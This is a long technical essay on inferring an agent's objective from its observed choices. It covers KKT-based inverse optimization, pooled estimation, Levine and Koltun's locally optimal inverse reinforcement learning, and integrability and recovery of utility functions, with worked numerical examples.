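Here is a made-up example. A baker makes *x*₁ trays of bread and *x*₂ trays of cakes, part-trays included, and values them at *V* = *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂. The learner wants the weights *c*₁ and *c*₂. In a small kitchen, the oven holds four trays and there is flour for only three trays of bread, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 4 and *x*₁ ≤ 3. The baker makes (3,1), three trays of bread and one of cakes. Both limits bind, and their outward directions are (1,1) and (1,0). The last KKT condition is therefore

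(c₁, c₂) = λ₁(1,1) + λ₂(1,0),

which gives *λ*₁ = *c*₂ and *λ*₂ = *c*₁ − *c*₂. Neither multiplier can be negative, so *c*₁ ≥ *c*₂ ≥ 0. A tray of bread is worth at least as much as a tray of cakes, but it could be worth a hundred times as much.

The baker then works in a larger kitchen, where the oven has room to spare. Bread takes two hours a tray and cakes take one. The baker has six hours and enough eggs for four trays of cakes, so the constraints are now 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 6 and *x*₂ ≤ 4. The baker makes one tray of bread and four of cakes, the point (1,4). The outward directions there are (2,1) and (0,1), and the same calculation gives 0 ≤ *c*₁ ≤ 2*c*₂. Combined with the result from the first kitchen, this means a tray of bread is worth between one and two trays of cakes.

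| Weights (*c*₁, *c*₂) | Best choice in the small kitchen | Best choice in the large kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | (3,1) | (3,0) |
| (3,2) | (3,1) | (1,4) |
| (1,2) | (0,4) | (1,4) |

Only the weights in the middle row fit both choices. With those weights, the oven's multiplier in the small kitchen is 2, because space for one more tray would let the baker add a tray of cakes, worth 2. The flour's multiplier is 1, because flour for one more tray of bread would let the baker replace a tray of cakes with one of bread, a gain of 1.

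Watching the baker make (3,1) in the small kitchen again adds no information, because the inequalities depend only on which limits bind. The large kitchen added information because different limits bind there, so it helps to choose new situations to observe.

The calculation also relied on *V* being linear. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the learner could use what it found at (3,1) and at (1,4) to constrain one pair of weights. If customers want the first tray of cakes much more than the fourth, the two choices constrain two different gradients, and the learner needs further assumptions to combine them into one *V*.

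### Watching the same choice many times

The baker's corners are typical of linear problems. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that if the feasible set is bounded with flat sides, and the weights of a linear objective are drawn from any probability distribution with a density, the best outcome is a single corner with probability one. Two corners can tie only if the weights are at right angles to the line between them, and weights drawn this way almost never are.

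So the learner typically sees a corner, and the weights that fit a corner fill a cone with as many dimensions as there are variables. Seeing the same choice again does not change the cone. Some methods loosen the optimality conditions slightly to allow for errors, which can only enlarge the set of weights that fit. An extra assumption, such as that no weight is negative, sometimes narrows the cone to a single direction, as it did at (3,0).

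Repeated records are still useful when they are noisy, because a learner can use many of them to work out what the choice was. The classical approach looks for a separate optimal outcome near each record and one objective that makes all of these outcomes optimal. It has to decide which constraints bind for each record, so the problem grows with the data. Ahmadi and colleagues instead fit one outcome to all the records and report the whole cone of objectives that would make it optimal. Their contribution is the analysis of what sharing one outcome achieves, and they do not claim that the idea itself is new.

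If the learner measures error by squared distance, only the average of the records matters. The method picks the outcome closest to that average among those that some objective could make optimal. The true choice is also one of those outcomes, so the estimate is at least as close to the average as the true choice is. The estimate's error is therefore at most twice the error of the average, which gives the bound

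expected error ≤ 2σ/√K,

where *K* is the number of records and *σ*² is the expected squared size of the noise in one record. With *σ* = 1, for example, 400 records bring the expected error down to 0.1 at most. In the simulations the average error was only 30 to 39% of the bound.

The savings in time are large. The table shows median times in seconds for simulated linear problems with 20 variables and 60 constraints.

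| Method | 10 records | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, squared error | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Pooled, absolute error | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Separate optima, checking one constraint at a time | 1.1 | 11.9 | 138 | 1,552 |
| Separate optima, standard formulation | 1.1 | over 600 | over 600 | not run |

With 50 variables and 10,000 records, the pooled method took 8 milliseconds for squared error and 8 seconds for absolute error. The standard formulation had already reached its ten-minute limit at 100 records.

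A good estimate of the choice can still give a bad estimate of the objective. Suppose noisy records of the baker's (3,1) average to (3.1,0.8). The nearest feasible point is (3,0.8), where only the flour limit binds. The only weights that fit this point are proportional to (1,0), so the learner would conclude that cakes are worthless. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a second stage that moves the estimate to a nearby corner, unless the corner fits the records much worse. This would restore (3,1) and its full cone of weights. In simulations with ten variables and squared error, the second stage recovered the exact corner in 75% of cases with 10 records and in every case with 1,000. With 500 variables or more, it never recovered the exact corner from 1,000 records.

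Picking one objective from the cone works badly. In the simulations, the weights returned by the pooled method pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to that of the true weights, however many records there were. The median cosine of the angle between them was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) cites a theorem that helps explain this. Given one feasible observation, a best-fitting set of weights is the direction at right angles to the nearest constraint, so the method can return a description of the constraint instead of the preference.

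Such weights also predict poorly, because every point on that side of the feasible set is equally good under them. In the ten-variable simulations, where each variable could range from −10 to 10, predictions from the fitted weights had median errors of 66 to 81, summed over the variables. The estimate of the choice itself, pooled from 10,000 records, was off by 0.06.

The guarantees assume that the noise averages to zero, which at a corner requires some records to lie outside the feasible set. If the baker sometimes makes less than planned and the records are accurate, the records average to a point inside the set, and collecting more of them will not correct the estimate.

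An application to real diets shows how unstable the set of binding constraints can be. Ahmadi and colleagues took food records from 243 American women with high blood pressure and either diabetes or prediabetes, and computed the closest diet that met a set of nutrient limits. For the 217 women with two days of records, the two days gave the same binding limits only 14% of the time. The women's actual diets did not meet the limits, so the computed diets are recommendations and give little evidence of what the women were trying to achieve.

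### Fitting an objective to imperfect choices

If the situation differs between observations, as in the two kitchens, the learner cannot average the choices. It needs one objective that fits all of them, and real data may not fit any objective exactly. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, look for the objective under which the choices come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions.

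This method assumes that the learner knows the constraints and can write the objective as a weighted sum of known functions. For any guess at the weights and multipliers, the learner can compute two residuals, which measure how far each observation is from satisfying two of the conditions. One is the gap between ∇*V* and the sum of scaled outward directions. The other is the product *λᵢ gᵢ*(*x*), which should be zero. The learner chooses the weights and multipliers together to make the residuals as small as possible. Both residuals are linear in the unknowns, so minimizing them is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently without solving the agent's own problem.

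If all the residuals are zero and the choices are feasible, the objective fits perfectly. If many remain large, the agent probably isn't maximising anything of the assumed form. The learner must also exclude the constant objective, usually by fixing one weight at 1 or making the weights add up to 1.

In one test, a simulated consumer bought five products at 200 different sets of prices. The true utility function was a sum of square roots, but Keshavarz and colleagues deliberately fitted a quadratic. The fitted function still predicted purchases at new prices with an error of about 6%. The consumer maximised utility minus the money spent, so the prices were a known part of the objective. When the consumer buys some of every product, the gradient of utility therefore equals the prices. This gives the learner the gradient's length as well as its direction, which is more than the normal-cone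 rule usually gives.

They also fitted the costs of producers in a small supply network, with an error of 9.6% on new demand levels. The multipliers can serve as prices for the customers. In one scenario, one customer's multiplier was 0.35 and the others' were about 0.01 or less, because that customer demanded a lot and only small producers could supply it.

Aswani and colleagues prove that when the recorded choices are noisy, this method's estimates can converge to the wrong answer as data accumulate, even if the right answer is identifiable. In their counterexample, an agent maximises (*θ* + *u*)*x* − *x*² with *x* between 0 and 10. The learner knows *u*, which is 0 or 20 with equal probability, and wants to find *θ*, whose true value is 10. The agent's best choice is *x* = 5 when *u* is 0. When *u* is 20, the best choice would be 15 without the constraint, so the agent chooses 10. Each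 recorded choice is off by 1, up or down at random.

When *u* is 0, the learner sees 4 or 6. No constraint binds, so the gradient should be zero, which gives *θ* = 8 or *θ* = 12. These average to the correct value, 10. When *u* is 20, the learner sees 9 or 11. At 9 the upper limit doesn't appear to bind, and a zero gradient would require *θ* = −2. A positive multiplier on the limit can explain part of the gap, but the method penalises this when the constraint doesn't bind. A record of 11 similarly pulls the estimate towards 2. With unlimited data, the estimate settles at about 6.59.

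The method goes wrong because it measures how far each record is from satisfying the optimality conditions, whereas the noise moves the record itself. A tiny movement off a boundary can change the conditions completely. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out that noise has zero probability of leaving a binding constraint exactly binding. The method therefore does worst at boundaries and corners, where almost all the best outcomes in linear problems lie.

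Aswani and colleagues instead choose the parameters whose predicted choices are closest to the recorded ones. (The pooled method also measures error this way.) They prove that this is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the truth if the parameters are identified. In a simulated linear problem with a true parameter of 1, the average errors were:

| Observations | KKT residuals | Distance between predicted and recorded choices |
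|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.869 | 0.262 |
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.817 | 0.001 |

The difference was much smaller (0.024 against 0.006 after 1,000 observations) in a quadratic problem, where more of the best choices lay away from the boundary. On real thermostat settings from a university building, the squared prediction error was 2.22 for KKT residuals and 1.31 for the consistent method.

The consistent method takes a lot of computation, though. Aswani and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard, and their most direct algorithm, which tries a grid of parameter values, is practical only when there are no more than four or five parameters. For objectives that are linear in the parameters, they also propose a method that needs less computation. It smooths the records using observations from similar situations, then solves a convex problem.

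KKT residuals remain popular because they take little computation. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) used the KKT conditions to model how three people moved their arms, and found that each person needed a separate model. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (2020) found a convex KKT method less robust to noise than methods with an explicit noise model. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2025) cites large errors from KKT fitting when the noise in joint angles was only 0.1 degrees. KKT fitting is a sensible default for clean data, but another method is probably better when a learner expects many binding constraints and noisy records.

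### Learning a reward from locally optimal paths

Inverse reinforcement learning has its own method for locally optimal behaviour, introduced by Levine and Koltun (2012) in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. Most earlier methods in the field assumed that the demonstrator had found the best or nearly the best path overall. Levine and Koltun point out that a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly and still choose a poor route.

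They treat a whole path as a single outcome. The agent chooses a list of actions *u*, such as the steering and acceleration at each moment, and known, deterministic laws of motion fix where those actions lead. The total reward along the path, *r*(*u*), plays the part of *V*. To allow for imperfect examples, they adopt the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

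P(u) = exp(r(u)) / Z.

Under this model, the agent makes few mistakes that lose a lot of reward and many that lose little. The difficulty is *Z*, the sum of exp(*r*) over every path the agent could have taken. The computation needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The exact calculation also compares the example with distant paths, so a driver on a poor route would look unlikely under the true reward.

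Levine and Koltun replace the reward with a quadratic approximation around the observed path. This uses the gradient *g* of the total reward with respect to the actions, and the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. The sum over all paths then becomes a standard integral of a bell curve, and the result is

log P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

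where *d* is the number of action variables along the whole path and |−*H*| is a determinant. At a peak *H* is negative definite, meaning that the reward curves downwards in every direction. The first term is then zero if the gradient is zero and negative otherwise, so it penalises rewards under which the example lies on a slope. The second term favours steep peaks. The third does not depend on the reward.

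Suppose there is a single action, the reward is −*k*/2 times the squared distance from a peak, and the observed action is a distance *e* from that peak. Then *g*²/*H* = −*ke*², and the formula becomes −½*ke*² + ½ log *k* − ½ log 2π, which is the logarithm of a normal density with variance 1/*k*. For *e* = 0.5, the most likely steepness is *k* = 4. The learner can therefore estimate steepness from the size of the agent's error, which it could not do with the normal-cone rule alone. The estimate is only as good as the assumption about how errors depend on reward. If every example lay exactly on a peak, the likelihood would keep rising as *k* grew, so there would be no best estimate.

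The method also assumes deterministic laws of motion, paths of fixed length, and a reward built from features that the learner can differentiate. The example must lie near a peak, because in a valley the logarithm of the determinant may not exist. To get the search started, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that makes every example look like a peak, then gradually reduce its weight to zero. The formula also integrates over all actions without limits, so it treats the example as an interior point. If a driver has the accelerator pressed to the floor, the reward may still be rising in that direction, and a learner using the formula would count the slope as an error.

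Levine and Koltun first tested the method on a simple navigation task. The true reward had one peak in the middle of a plane and four pits around it, and the learner had to reconstruct it from a grid of 25 bell-shaped features. They scored each learned reward by finding the globally best paths under it from 32 new starting points and measuring how much true reward those paths lost. Their method converged to the right behaviour from both globally and locally optimal examples. Two earlier methods did not converge with locally optimal examples, however many they received.

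Each example reveals only the shape of the reward nearby, but this local information was enough to find globally good paths. It was enough because a weight learned in one place applies wherever that feature is active, and the examples covered the plane. The learner could not have done this if the features had carried no information about unvisited places.

A second task used a simulated robot arm with two to eight joints. As the number of joints grew, the quality of the learned reward stayed about the same, and the computing time rose only moderately. One of the earlier methods was impractical with more than two joints.

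The last test used sixteen 13-second examples of people driving a simulated car aggressively, evasively or as a tailgater. There was no true reward to check against, so Levine and Koltun compared the optimal paths for the learned rewards with human driving left out of the training data. The "behind" and "in front" measures count the time spent within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Seconds behind | Seconds in front |
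|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun consider the match between learned and human driving close. The aggressive driver's speed does match closely, but the learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the human one and never gets in front of another driver. The three driving styles are easy to tell apart in the learned rewards, but this is a weaker result than recovering what each driver wanted.

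Levine and Koltun also acknowledge that their method wastes information when the demonstrator has found the best path, because it treats every example as only locally optimal.

Later researchers kept the quadratic approximation for some problems and replaced it for others. *Diversity in Action* (2020) uses it to infer the rewards of several interacting agents at once. It lists sampling as the main alternative, in which the learner estimates *Z* from a selection of other paths. Sampling generally means solving a full reinforcement learning problem every time the learner revises the reward, and Levine and Koltun set out to avoid that computation. If the samples include distant, better paths, the learner also goes back to assigning a low probability to a driver's poor route.

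## Combining many local optima into one value function

Without features like Levine and Koltun's, a learner has only the normal-cone rule. Where a known boundary is smooth, this rule gives the direction in which *V* rises. With enough of these directions, the learner can draw the level sets of *V*.

### From slopes to level sets

Suppose a shopper always buys some of both goods, and the price ratio at every bundle (*x*₁,*x*₂) it buys is

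p₁/p₂ = x₂/(2x₁).

The gradient of *V* then points in the direction of the prices. A level set is perpendicular to the gradient, so at each bundle it has the same slope as the budget line, −*p*₁/*p*₂.

At (1,2) the price ratio is 1, so the shopper would be about equally well off after trading a small amount of the second good for the same amount of the first. The learner can take a small step in that direction, look up the price ratio at the new bundle, and step again. This is Euler's method for differential equations. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) uses it to approximate level sets. When the first good reaches 4, the bundle contains 0.63 of the second good if each step is one unit, 0.84 if it is half a unit, and 0.97 if it is a tenth. As the steps shrink, the endpoint approaches (4,1).

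Integrating the slope equation gives the exact curve. The equation *dx*₂/*dx*₁ = −*x*₂/(2*x*₁) rearranges to 2*dx*₂/*x*₂ = −*dx*₁/*x*₁, so ln *x*₁ + 2 ln *x*₂ is constant along a level set. Therefore *x*₁*x*₂² is also constant, and it equals 4 at both (1,2) and (4,1).

The shopper could not afford (4,1) when it bought (1,2), or (1,2) when it bought (4,1). It bought (1,2) with 3 to spend at prices (1,1), where (4,1) would have cost 5. It bought (4,1) with 12 to spend at prices (1,8), where (1,2) would have cost 17. The steps connect the two bundles. Each step follows a budget line, so the shopper could have afforded the next bundle when it chose the current one, and the next bundle cannot be better. Hence (1,2) is at least as good as (4,0.97), and shorter steps bring the 0.97 as close to 1 as the learner likes. Stepping back from (4,1) in the same way shows that (4,1) is at least as good as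 any (1,*y*) with *y* below 2. If *V* is continuous, the two bundles have the same value.

### Recovery up to an increasing transformation

Let *V* be any smooth objective that fits these price ratios and rises with both quantities. Along a curve where *x*₁*x*₂² is constant, *V* changes at the rate ∇*V*·*d*, where *d* is the direction of the curve. This rate is zero at every point, so *V* is constant on the curve. Therefore *V* = *f*(*x*₁*x*₂²) for some function *f*. Increasing both quantities raises both *x*₁*x*₂² and *V*, so *f* is increasing.

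Conversely, every increasing *f* fits, because it preserves the ranking of bundles. The functions *x*₁*x*₂², its cube root and ln *x*₁ + 2 ln *x*₂ all lead to the same purchases.

The proof uses only slopes, so it also works for choices that are only locally best. But each level set must be in one piece, because the learner can tell that two points have the same value only by following a curve within the level set from one to the other.

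Hosoya proves more generally that if an objective fits the gradient directions at all bundles, and more is better, then fixing its values along one ray from the origin fixes it everywhere. In the example, requiring every bundle (*a*,*a*) to have the value *a* leaves only one objective, the cube root of *x*₁*x*₂².

Another way to choose the numbers is to use money. Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, starts from a demand function, which lists what the shopper buys at every combination of prices and income. The shopper in the example spends a third of its income on the first good. If the second good costs 1 and the first costs *p*, the income *m* that keeps the shopper equally well off as *p* changes satisfies

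dm/dp = x₁ = m/(3p),

because a small price rise costs the shopper the rise times the quantity it buys. The solution is proportional to the cube root of *p*. A shopper with 3 to spend at *p* = 1 therefore needs 6 at *p* = 8, where it buys (0.25,4), another bundle with *x*₁*x*₂² = 4. The learner can take as a bundle's value the income needed to be equally well off at some fixed reference prices. The bundle (1,2) is worth 3 if the reference price of the first good is 1, and 6 if it is 8. Other reference prices give other numbers, but the ranking is always the same.

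Hosoya requires the gradient's direction to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any bounded region away from the edges, its rate of change from bundle to bundle cannot exceed some limit. Otherwise, several curves with the right slopes might pass through the same bundle. Hosoya credits Mas-Colell's *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (1977) with an actual case in which uniqueness fails. A similar condition matters when the learner has to estimate demand. According to *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022), if demand is only continuous, the error in the recovered objective need not vanish even when the error in demand does.

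### When the slopes do not fit together

With two goods, the slopes always join up into curves. With three or more, the gradient's direction at a bundle determines a small flat patch of roughly equally good bundles around it, and these patches may not fit together into surfaces. In economics, the integrability problem is the question of whether they do.

As a made-up example of failure, suppose an agent holding (*x*₁,*x*₂,*x*₃) values a unit of each good at *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₁ respectively. It will accept all of these one-for-one swaps in turn:

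| Holding | Value of a unit of each good | Gives up | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (2,3,1) | third good | second good |
| (1,3,2) | (3,2,1) | third good | first good |
| (2,3,1) | (3,1,2) | second good | first good |
| (3,2,1) | (2,1,3) | second good | third good |
| (3,1,2) | (1,2,3) | first good | third good |
| (2,1,3) | (1,3,2) | first good | second good |

In every row, the agent gives up a unit it values at 1 for a unit it values at 3. These values change during the swap, but the good it receives stays the more valuable one throughout. After six improvements the agent is back at (1,2,3). No objective fits these choices, because it would have to rise six times and end at its starting value. A trader who kept a small part of each unit could leave the agent with less of everything. Samuelson (1950), in *The problem of integrability in utility theory*, described a similar "easily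 cheated" agent, who accepts three exchanges it considers fair and ends up with less than it started with.

Jean Ville proposed in 1946 that a rational agent's exchange values should allow no loop on which every small move is an improvement. Hosoya proves that, for locally Lipschitz values, this condition holds exactly when some objective has level sets that fit them. There is also a test that doesn't require searching for loops. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the agent's values for three goods, an objective exists if and only if almost everywhere

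g₁(∂g₂/∂x₃ − ∂g₃/∂x₂) + g₂(∂g₃/∂x₁ − ∂g₁/∂x₃) + g₃(∂g₁/∂x₂ − ∂g₂/∂x₁) = 0.

For the agent in the table, the left side is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, which is never zero. With more than three goods, the equation must hold for every set of three.

Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa stated the conditions for demand functions in 1971. Let *xᵢ*(*p*,*m*) be the demand for good *i* at prices *p* and income *m*, and define

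σᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

This measures how demand for good *i* responds to the price of good *j* when the shopper gets just enough extra money to compensate for the price rise. As Border sets out the theorem, an objective that generates the demand exists if the shopper spends its whole income, demand is differentiable, and the σᵢⱼ satisfy two conditions:

- **Symmetry**, σᵢⱼ = σⱼᵢ. A penny on the price of tea changes compensated demand for coffee by as much as a penny on coffee changes compensated demand for tea.
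- **Negative semidefiniteness**, Σ σᵢⱼ*vᵢvⱼ* ≤ 0 for every list of numbers *v*. When prices change, compensated purchases do not shift, on balance, towards the goods that became more expensive.

There is also a limit on how sharply demand may respond to income. Symmetry alone guarantees a solution only near each starting point, and this limit extends the solution to all prices.

With three or more goods, symmetry is very restrictive. Hosoya shows that the exchange values that satisfy Ville's condition are "nowhere dense" among all possible exchange values, which implies that arbitrarily small changes can break it. A learner working from estimates should therefore expect small violations and test whether they are larger than the noise. In 1975, Barten and Geyskens reported rejecting symmetry and negative semidefiniteness together for German consumption data, but not for Dutch data.

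A clear failure means that no single fixed objective explains the choices. The record may mix several people's choices, or one person's tastes may have changed. Vilfredo Pareto linked failures to the order in which people consume goods. The agent may also have trouble settling on a bundle. Hosoya considers an agent who knows only which small changes are improvements. Such an agent is sure to approach its stopping point, whatever improving moves it makes, only if its exchange values fit a quasi-concave objective. (An objective is quasi-concave if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of them.) If Ville's condition fails, some sequences of improvements lead back to where they started.

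Weaker conclusions may still be possible. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, study shoppers who never contradict themselves on any pair of purchases but may over longer chains. The paper explains each pairwise choice by its own "local" utility function. It also derives new bounds on preferences, because the usual ones can be uninformative for such shoppers.

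### Two peaks that local choices cannot compare

Even when an objective exists, locally best choices can leave more open than one increasing transformation. The following example and the rule about hills after it are original derivations, not published results. Let *V* and *W* be two objectives on the interval from 0 to 5 that run in straight lines between these values:

| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
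|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| *W* | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Whether an outcome is a local maximum on an interval depends only on which way the objective slopes next to it. *V* and *W* slope the same way everywhere, so they have the same local maxima on every interval. These are 1 and 4 on [0,5], and the endpoints 2 and 3 on [2,3]. No record of locally best choices from intervals, however long, can distinguish *V* from *W*. Yet *W* is not an increasing transformation of *V*, because *V* ranks 4 above 1 and *W* ranks 1 above 4.

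A single global choice from [0,5] distinguishes *V* from *W*, since an agent with objective *V* picks 4 and an agent with objective *W* picks 1. But the learner has to know that the choice is global. Suppose *V* is the true objective and the agent starts near 0, climbs to 1 and stops. A learner who treats this as a global choice will rank the peaks wrongly, as with the rising tariff. If the agent starts at 3 on another day and climbs to 4, the learner may not notice the mistake, because it can conclude that an agent who chooses both outcomes from the same set likes them equally.

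### A separate scale for each hill

With more than one dimension, the problem is like reading a map of an island that shows contour lines and which way is uphill, but no heights. The island has two summits with a pass between them. Below the pass, each contour runs round both hills. Above it, each hill has its own contours, and the map gives no way to compare their heights with those on the other hill, so it can't show which summit is higher.

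If *V* is continuous and the outcomes with *V* > *c* form separate pieces for some height *c*, then *V* can be transformed on one piece without changing the local maxima in any feasible set. The new objective equals *c* + *φ*(*V* − *c*) on that piece, where *φ* is any continuous increasing function with *φ*(0) = 0, and equals *V* elsewhere. The local maxima stay the same because *φ* preserves the order within the piece, nothing changes outside it, and an outcome at exactly height *c* still has the same neighbours above and below it. In the two-peak example, *c* is 0, and multiplying the left hill by 3/2 and the right hill by 2/3 turns *V* into *W*.

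This freedom is limited. On the island, the learner can still infer that everything above the pass, on either hill, is better than everything below it. It can also rank all the outcomes on a hill with one summit, because each contour there is a single ring. (Separate valleys below a pass have the same freedom as separate hills above it.) The learner can infer less on a line, because there is no way around a peak. For example, it cannot compare 0.5 with 1.5 from locally best choices, although they lie on the same hill.

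The rule also assumes the agent may be searching only a tiny neighbourhood. If the learner knows the agent compares everything within three units, and the agent stays at 4 when 1 is available, then the agent has compared the two peaks and its choice rules out *W*.

### What straight constraints never show

So far, the learner has known the uphill direction everywhere, but straight budget lines cannot always reveal it. For example, the level sets of *V* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² are arcs that bulge away from the origin. At prices (1,1), an agent with 2 to spend could buy (1,1), where the gradient is proportional to the prices, as the normal-cone rule requires. But (1,1) is worth 2, the least of any bundle on the budget line, while (2,0) and (0,2) are worth 4. Hosoya uses the exchange values of this objective to show that a point satisfying the rule need not be a maximum.

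This is why straight budgets never reveal the gradient inside a dent, whether the agent chooses globally or only locally. The economist Harold Hotelling noted that a dent in a level set shows up only as a jump in demand when the price ratio changes, and that the size of the jump does not reveal the dent's depth.

An agent that chooses globally at least reveals where the jump happens, but one that chooses locally may not. Compare *x*₁² + *x*₂² with *x*₁² + 4*x*₂² (the comparison is again an original derivation). On every straight budget, both have exactly two local maxima, spending everything on the first good and spending everything on the second, so locally optimal choices from straight budgets cannot distinguish them. A single global choice can. At prices (2,3) with 6 to spend, the two local maxima are (3,0) and (0,2). The first objective gives them values of 9 and 4, and the second gives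 them 9 and 16, so a global optimizer would choose (3,0) under the first objective and (0,2) under the second.

A curved constraint can reveal the gradient's direction at a bundle the agent would not choose under a straight one. Suppose a steeply rising tariff makes *a* units of one good and *b* of the other cost *a*⁴ + *b*⁴. With 2 to spend, an agent with the objective *x*₁² + *x*₂² will choose (1,1), because the boundary bends more sharply there than the level set. The boundary's outward normal at (1,1) points along (1,1), so the learner knows the gradient's direction there. An agent with the objective *x*₁² + 4*x*₂² would not stay at that bundle, since its gradient there points along (1,4).

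In principle this works at every outcome where a twice-differentiable *V* has a nonzero gradient. Let *L* be the gradient's length and *K* a bound on how strongly *V* curves nearby (the size of its second derivatives). If the feasible set is a small ball that touches the outcome from the downhill side, a feasible move of length *s* loses at least about *Ls*²/(2*r*) to the slope, where *r* is the ball's radius, and gains at most *Ks*²/2 from the curvature. So the outcome is a local maximum whenever *r* is less than *L*/*K*. A learner who could set such constraints anywhere could draw the full contour map, and would still not know which of two separate summits was higher. (This argument is also an original derivation.)

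Some real budget constraints are curved. *Nonparametric Tests of Maximizing Behavior Subject to Nonlinear Sets* gives the examples of progressive and regressive taxes and of households that produce goods themselves. The direction of the curve matters. With bulk discounts, a finite record of globally best choices that satisfies GARP always fits a concave objective. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) shows that even an infinite record of this kind fits a preference for mixtures, as quasi-concavity requires.

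Other budgets can refute it, and Quah and Tang give an exact test. The test looks for a group of bundles in which no member could be the worst. In the earlier example with the rising tariff, (4,0) and (0,4) form such a group because both were strictly better than their midpoint. If the record shows 20 bundles to be strictly better than something, there are about a million groups to check, but Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 20 checks.

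### Assumptions that remove the problem

If more is always better, *V* has no separate hills. It takes each value at most once along any ray from the origin, so each level set is a single connected surface. A learner who knows the gradient's direction everywhere can then recover *V* up to one increasing transformation. But the assumption does not help the learner recover *V* where its level sets are dented. For example, *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + 4*x*₂² both always increase, yet locally optimal choices from straight budgets still can't distinguish them.

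Adding quasi-concavity solves that problem too, as long as the feasible set is convex. Every local maximum is then a global one, as it is for concave objectives. Suppose the agent is at *x* and some feasible *y* is better. Taking a little away from *y* gives a *y′* that is still better than *x*. Every mixture of *x* and *y′* is at least as good as *x*. Mixing *x* with *y* in the same proportions gives more, so the result is strictly better than *x*. It is also feasible and can be as close to *x* as we like, so *x* was not a local maximum. A learner who can rely on all three assumptions can treat locally best choices as globally best and use the methods of revealed preference.

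The assumption that more is always better is reasonable for money and for anything people can freely discard. It is false for sleep, salt, room temperature and the number of dinner guests, which all have an ideal level. A learner can sometimes restore the assumption by measuring something else, such as free time instead of hours worked, but this requires knowing in advance whether people want more or less of the original quantity.

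Quasi-concavity seems right for many everyday trade-offs, like how much bread and how much cheese to buy, but wrong for choices that require commitment. Someone might be happy as a surgeon or as a concert violinist, but half the training for each would leave them unable to do either job. A house midway between a person's work and their parents may be too far from both. The family with the fish dinners also violated the assumption, since it preferred both zero and three fish dinners a week to one. Feasible sets are often not convex either, because people usually can't choose a fraction of a job or a house.

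Economists have good reasons for assuming quasi-concavity, but few of them are evidence that people's preferences satisfy it. Quah and Tang note that the assumption helps guarantee that markets and games have an equilibrium. Ordinary purchases at fixed prices cannot refute it, so its long record of fitting such data gives it little support.

The assumptions are probably good enough for small adjustments within one way of life, but poor for comparing different ways of life. A learner who applies them to both will treat someone's having settled into a life as proof that they prefer it to every other life open to them. It would be safer to report a separate ranking for each hill, and to rank outcomes on different hills only when the learner has seen the person seriously consider both.

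## When the constraints are unknown

Every method so far has relied on knowing which outcomes were available to the agent. Observers often don't know this, so they can't tell whether an agent stopped because it could not go further or because it did not want to.

### "Could not" and "would not"

Suppose an agent chooses a number *x* and has the objective *V*(*x*) = −(*x* − 5)². Its best choice would be 5, but it cannot go above 3, so it chooses 3. An agent with no limit and the objective −(*x* − 5)² − 4*x* would also choose 3, because the slope of that objective, −2(*x* − 5) − 4, is zero there. If nothing in the situation changes, the learner cannot distinguish the two explanations by observing more choices. If the supposed limit rises to 4, an agent with the first objective moves to 4, while an agent with the second stays at 3.

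The 4 in the term −4*x* is the slope of *V* at 3, which is the multiplier on the limit. For a concave objective like this one, a learner can always replace a binding limit with a per-unit charge equal to the multiplier and get the same choice. But each charge works for only one position of the limit. If the limit were 4, the multiplier would be 2, so a charge of 4 would be too high.

If the unknown limit can differ for every observation, the earlier argument applies and any objective fits. The observations can rule out some objectives if the limit stays the same throughout. Every outcome the agent chose on one occasion was then available on all the others, so the learner can count it among the options the agent passed up.

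For example, suppose the agent also pays a known toll of *k* per unit, and that *k* changes from day to day. The learner assumes that the objective before the toll is −(*x* − *t*)² for some unknown target *t*. Without a limit, the agent would choose *t* − *k*/2.

| Toll per unit | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice with target 5 and limit 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Choice with target 3 and no limit | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

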